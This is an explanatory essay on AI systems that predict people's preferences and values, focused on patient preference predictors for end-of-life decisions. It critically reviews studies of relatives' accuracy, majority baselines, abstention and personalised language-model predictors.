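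Most work on asking about preferences has little to do with morality. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* instructs the model in one comparison system to find out how users want information presented, such as how much detail they like, and to leave out any preference that the conversation gives no evidence for. The second instruction would also suit a profile of someone's values.

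Researchers also often replace the person with a simulation. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) tests a trained questioner on simulated users, each with a written profile. The questioner starts with an empty profile and asks up to ten questions. If the simulated user's profile contains the answer, the questioner adds it to its own profile. Otherwise, it records "No Preference". The score depends on how closely the wording of the two profiles matches.

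Real people don't have a complete set of views to consult. If Maria has never considered whether people should sell blood plasma, she may form a view on the spot when asked and hold a different one next week. Recording "no preference" would also be a mistake if she cared about the issue but hadn't made up her mind.

### When declining has a cost

Declining can do harm. Suppose Maria has asked her assistant to give her yearly donation to whichever of two charities she would prefer. An offer to match her gift ends at midnight, and the assistant can't reach her. If it declines, neither charity gets the matching money. Baidya describes declining as a safe option that avoids harm but provides no useful information, although it avoids harm only when nothing bad happens in the meantime.

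If declining costs c points, the system should answer when p is above:

(k − c) ÷ (1 + k)

With k at 3, a cost of 1 lowers the threshold from 75% to 50%. This changes when the assistant should act, but it doesn't change what anyone knows about Maria. The assistant could donate to the charity it thinks she would more likely choose and tell her that it had to guess. It shouldn't record the donation as her judgement, because a later system might then treat the guess as personal evidence.

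Flags have a different weakness because people can ignore them. Suppose the system in the 100-question example shows its answers to the 55 questions that the detector rejects, but flags them as unreliable. Of those answers, 26.5 are right and 28.5 are wrong. With k at 2, the detector's score falls from 4.5 to about zero if users act on 15% of the flagged answers. If they act on all of them, the score is −26, the same as with no detector.

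A system can make flags harder to ignore by showing two opposing answers with equal prominence, or by naming the missing evidence instead of giving a percentage. It could also withhold the answer, though users could then ask a chatbot that doesn't abstain. It is unclear whether any of these methods work for predictions about a person's values. Researchers could study this by recording what people do after they see a flag.

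Coverage may also be too low for the system to be worth using. A system that required an explicit statement about the kind of situation in each dilemma would have answered only about 1% of the multiple-choice dilemmas in Su and colleagues' interview study. Asking Maria questions or making narrower claims can raise coverage. For example, a system may lack the evidence to predict whether she accepts paying donors but still have good evidence that she would reject any scheme that recruits people in debt.

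Lowering the threshold raises coverage too, but the extra answers will probably have the least evidence behind them. Total coverage can also look good when the system answers only questions on which nearly everyone agrees. Developers should therefore report coverage separately for questions on which the person disagrees with the majority, because a system that almost never answers those would tell Maria no more than an opinion poll.

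## Deciding for patients who cannot speak for themselves

Suppose Maria has a severe stroke and can no longer communicate. Her doctors need to know whether to try to restart her heart if it stops. She never wrote an advance directive, a document stating what treatment she would want if she lost the ability to decide. She can't answer questions from a system that predicts her values, and her doctors still have to decide, because doing nothing when her heart stops would mean choosing not to resuscitate her.

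Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, describe the usual order of standards for making these decisions. Doctors should first follow any wishes the patient has already expressed about the treatment. If there are none, whoever decides for her should work out what she would have chosen, using her values, past choices and remarks on related subjects. If too little is known to do that, they should choose what is best for her.

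Substituted judgement means deciding as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. A predictor can help only with the factual question.

### How well relatives predict

Researchers usually test relatives by asking people what they would want in imagined emergencies, then asking a relative to guess their answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) reports that relatives guessed correctly about 68% of the time across 16 such studies covering 2,595 pairs of people. Relatives whom patients had chosen to speak for them did no better than the next of kin, and several studies found that doctors did worse.

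Relatives can also score well without knowing much about the patient. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives matched the choices of 200 patients 76.5% of the time across four stroke scenarios. In the scenario with a choice between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, they were right 96% of the time. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so predicting that every patient wanted it would have been right 97.5% of the time.

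People also overestimate how well they know their partners' wishes. *I Wish I Knew* (Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2025) compared 667 older Swiss adults' guesses about their partners with the partners' own answers. More than 80% felt they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. On average, they guessed the partner's exact answer to only 5.1 of 11 questions about what matters at the end of life, though they usually knew whether the partner considered something important.

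Talking about treatment beforehand may improve relatives' accuracy less than people expect, but the evidence is mixed. Shalowitz and colleagues found that it made no difference. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a study of 50 pairs that linked prior discussion with a 29% increase in accuracy.

### Predicting from similar patients

A simple rule can predict patients' treatment choices as accurately as their relatives do. Shalowitz and colleagues predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right 78.5% of the time, and relatives were right 78.4% of the time in the same scenarios. These scenarios were probably easier to predict than average, and some were so vague that the researchers had to decide whether the outlook counted as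 good or bad.

The rule is a majority baseline that accounts for the patient's medical outlook. In one American survey the team cites, 75% of people said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. The rule applies that answer to everyone, including people who would want treatment.

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more detailed patient preference predictor. As Funer and Hempeler describe it, a large survey would record people's circumstances, attitudes, experiences and treatment preferences, and a statistical model would use the results to predict what a similar patient would want. Doctors and relatives could use the prediction as an aid to discussion, as a default that applied unless a relative objected, or as a stronger default that they could reject only for compelling reasons.

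Critics object that this treats the patient as a member of a group. If most women of Maria's age and religion would refuse resuscitation, it would predict that she would too, whatever her own reasons. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews the debate and reports this objection, along with the concern that demographic predictions reduce a person's autonomy to general patterns.

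Refolo and colleagues cite a survey in which 78.9% of 1,169 people said they would want doctors to use such a predictor if a car accident left them unable to decide. People can reasonably prefer an informed guess to an uninformed one. But their consent doesn't make the guess evidence about their own values, so doctors should still describe it as an estimate of what similar people want.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first working predictor, which used data from 1,811 Swiss survey participants to predict whether they would want resuscitation. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third added more about individual preferences. All three did better than participants' partners, but the gain was modest, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

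In the sample that Meier and colleagues drew from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been right about 63% of the time. The best model appears to have done only about seven percentage points better than that, though the comparison is rough because the two samples differ.

Even a perfect score would show only that the model could predict people's current answers. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, which uses the same survey, only 9.3% of participants knew that a 70-year-old who receives resuscitation outside a hospital is very unlikely to survive until discharge. Those who knew were 18 percentage points less likely to want resuscitation. A predictor trained on these participants' answers may well learn preferences that rest on a mistake, though this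 difference doesn't prove that correct information would change people's minds.

### A model trained on the patient's own records

The personalised patient preference predictor is meant to answer the objection about groups. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on material by or about the patient. They begin with a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Her own writing might show that she would accept it, even if most women like her would refuse.

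The proposal includes several sources of data, ideally used with permission the patient gave in advance:

- emails, social media posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors
- the patient's earlier answers to questions about hypothetical treatments
- choices in specially designed games that make people trade one value against another
- answers from relatives about what the patient would want

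Developers could also start from a model trained on population data and train it longer on the most medically relevant material. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want and how they would want others to decide, such as how much say to give the family. It would also estimate how certain the patient would be and how strongly they would hold each preference.

Earp and colleagues had not built such a system, but they argued that it would need to be only somewhat more accurate than relatives, whose accuracy they put near chance. A simple population rule already matches relatives, so a better test is whether using the patient's own data gives more accurate predictions than that rule.

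### Unhelpful or unnecessary?

In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a personalised predictor is a poor choice whether or not the patient's record contains relevant evidence. In her example, a car crash leaves Alice unconscious and brain-damaged, and she would be completely paralysed if she survived on life support.

Suppose Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and dependent on a machine. A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but her family could learn the same thing by reading the message. They would also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was serious. The model's prediction would hide these details.

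If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the predictor still gives an answer based on its original training. Her family might mistake this for her own view, especially if the predictor writes in her style. That would substitute the predictor's answer for hers, and she can't correct it.

Marchegiani also considers a case in which Alice's record is contradictory. For years she repeated her church's teaching that withdrawing life support was a sin, but she recently told a friend that she had begun to doubt it. Marchegiani expects a fine-tuned model to repeat the older view because it appears more often. That is plausible but untested, and a model given the messages with their dates in its prompt might do better.

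She instead proposes a retriever that would search the record and show the patient's exact words, with dates and sources, sorted into evidence for and against treatment. This would make the evidence much easier to check, but would also expose more of the patient's private messages. Sorting the evidence also involves some of the same guesswork as prediction. In her illustration, the retriever lists Alice's registration as an organ donor as a sign that she might refuse life support, and a remark that faith is important to her as a sign that she might accept it. Neither conclusion follows, because organ donors can want treatment and religious people can refuse it. The retriever would be safer if it showed the passages without sorting them.

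The dilemma also doesn't cover records that contain many weak clues. Suppose Maria never mentioned resuscitation but made five separate remarks, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse it as from someone who would accept it. If the remarks are independent and the starting odds are even, the odds that she would refuse are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. No single remark settles the question, so a predictor that combined them correctly would provide information about her likely choice that a list of quotations doesn't.

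A predictor could also help if patients had made many choices between competing values while they were well, though the kidney experiment suggests using a simple classifier instead of a language model.

### The proponents' reply

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) replied to their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* a month before Marchegiani's paper appeared, so they address related objections but not hers. One objection was that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the views most common in its original training data. They call this a technical problem, because developers can change how strongly fine-tuning affects the model, and they want to build a predictor and test it.

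That would help if the model were failing to use relevant evidence, but no amount of training on Maria's letters about gardening would show whether she would want resuscitation.

They also suggest that the model could give reasons, such as a 1990 email in which a patient said he would never want to live unable to communicate. This would be valuable if the email existed, but a fine-tuned model can invent a quotation. Someone would have to find the original, so the system would also need a retriever.

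Their reply is stronger on the problems with the alternatives. People have promoted advance directives for decades with limited success, many patients have no suitable relative, and relatives can find these decisions very distressing. A predictor no more accurate than relatives might still help a patient who has nobody to decide for them. But that patient would gain little from personalisation if the model only predicted what most people want.

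The reply also cites the interview study by Park and colleagues, and argues that about 85% accuracy would be much better than most relatives achieve. But that figure is the model's accuracy divided by the rate at which people gave the same answers when retested. The model matched only about 69% of people's answers, close to the 68% for relatives. The questions were too different for a direct comparison, but the study gives no reason to think the model would do better than relatives.

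Earp and colleagues want to predict what fits the patient's deeper values, which can differ from what the patient would choose. If a patient refused an injection only because of a morbid fear of needles, the researchers wouldn't want the predictor to repeat that refusal. This brings the target closer to considered judgement, but it makes the predictor harder to test. A test that compared its answers with people's stated choices would count a correct answer as wrong whenever the choice came only from such a fear.

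### What an agreement rate of 86.7% counts

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent meant to speak for people in decisions about resuscitation. Fifteen adults aged 41 to 68 told the agent which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. The agent used GPT-4o, which received this information in its prompt rather than through fine-tuning.

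Each participant then considered five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. For each one, they first chose whether they would want resuscitation, then saw the agent's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed with the recommendation. Their feedback went into the prompt for the next scenario.

| What the researchers could count | Decisions out of 75 | Share |
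|---|---|---|
| The participant agreed after seeing the agent's answer | 65 | 86.7% |
| The agent's answer matched the participant's earlier choice | 56 | 74.7% |
| The commonest choice in each scenario matched the participant's | 53 | 70.7% |

The study reports the first of these, 86.7%. That figure includes nine decisions where the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then accepted its recommendation. The second row is a better measure of prediction, and it is only three decisions above the majority baseline. That baseline is slightly too high because it includes each participant's own choice, but with 15 people a three-decision difference could easily be chance.

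The agent contradicted participants 19 times, and they accepted its answer in almost half of those cases. Some may have found its reasons convincing and improved their judgement, while others may have deferred to a confident explanation. If people can change their minds so quickly about their own deaths, relatives may find it even harder to resist a wrong prediction of what a dying patient would want.

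### What clinical models do with a stated preference

A correct prediction also has to affect the treatment doctors choose. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested how much four models changed their recommendations when given a patient's preferences. One case involved cancer and the other chest discomfort. Each was presented with either no stated preference or one of 12 statements, such as one saying that quality of life mattered more than its length. The models rated how aggressive their recommended treatment was on a scale of 1 to 5.

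| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, even when their recommendations hardly changed. So a sentence about Maria's wishes in a model's answer is poor evidence that those wishes affected the recommendation. Telling GPT-5.2 to list the patient's values before reasoning about the case didn't make it more responsive to them.

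The size of the changes is harder to interpret. Basu describes them as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but they come to 13% to 27% on a scale whose ends are four points apart. Also, a model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point. More importantly, nobody established how much each statement should have changed the treatment. A small change may be right when the medical facts strongly favour one option.

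The models rated their own recommendations, and Basu ran each combination only once. All four models are now out of date. The differences between their defaults still matter, because one model could recommend more aggressive treatment than another for a patient whose wishes nobody knows.

### No test against patients' real decisions

No study seems to have tested a predictor against treatment decisions that patients made. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?* (Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 saw five choices between kidney transplant offers and predicted a sixth correctly 80.0% of the time, up from 75.5% when it saw only one. But a statistical model fitted to real patients' answers to hypothetical questions had generated all these choices, and real people may be less consistent.

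Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, report that no hospital had put a predictor into clinical use in the 18 years since one was first proposed. Even if a hospital did, doctors could rarely check the predictor's answers, because many patients die or never recover the ability to decide, and illness may have changed the views of those who recover it.

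Earp and colleagues suggest studying people who are close to losing capacity and, if they recover, asking them again. Researchers could also record a prediction before a competent patient makes a real decision about resuscitation or surgery, then compare it with what the patient chooses. They would need the majority baseline and the relatives' guesses for the same decisions. Competent patients may differ from incapacitated ones, but this would at least test predictions of real choices.

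### When the record doesn't settle the question

If the system abstains, Maria's doctors and family still have to decide what to do. The system can show them any relevant passages and list what evidence is missing.

Doctors should turn first to the people who know Maria, who may remember conversations that were never recorded. Since the agent's answers changed people's minds so easily, doctors should ask relatives what Maria would have wanted, and why, before showing them a prediction. Relatives may also want to keep control of the decision. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions supported using predictors, but a common view was that relatives should determine how decisions are made. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests.

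If Maria has no relatives, or her relatives don't know either, her doctors have to consider her best interests. Funer and Hempeler describe this standard as partly a matter of what a reasonable person would want in her situation, so population data is legitimately useful here. The doctors can say that most people would refuse a treatment that leaves them permanently unconscious, without claiming that Maria would have refused it.

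Weak evidence is also a reason to choose an option that doctors can reverse. Ahmad (2025) points out in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* that a mistaken recommendation not to resuscitate can end a life the patient wanted to continue, while doctors and relatives can still review a mistaken recommendation to treat. A system should therefore need much stronger evidence to conclude that Maria would refuse treatment than that she would accept it. Her doctors could start treatment, agree on a date to review it, and meanwhile search her letters and learn more about her chances of recovery.

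But continuing treatment can also harm Maria, since she might have considered life in that condition worse than death. A reversible option is most useful when the delay is likely to bring new evidence. Without a review date, it can become permanent without anyone having decided that for her.

The best time to use a predictor may be while Maria can still disagree with it. Earp and colleagues discuss a suggestion that it could draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve. Her approval would make the directive her own decision, which deserves more weight than a prediction. She should answer the main questions before she sees the draft, so that she doesn't adopt the model's suggestions just because they are already on the page.
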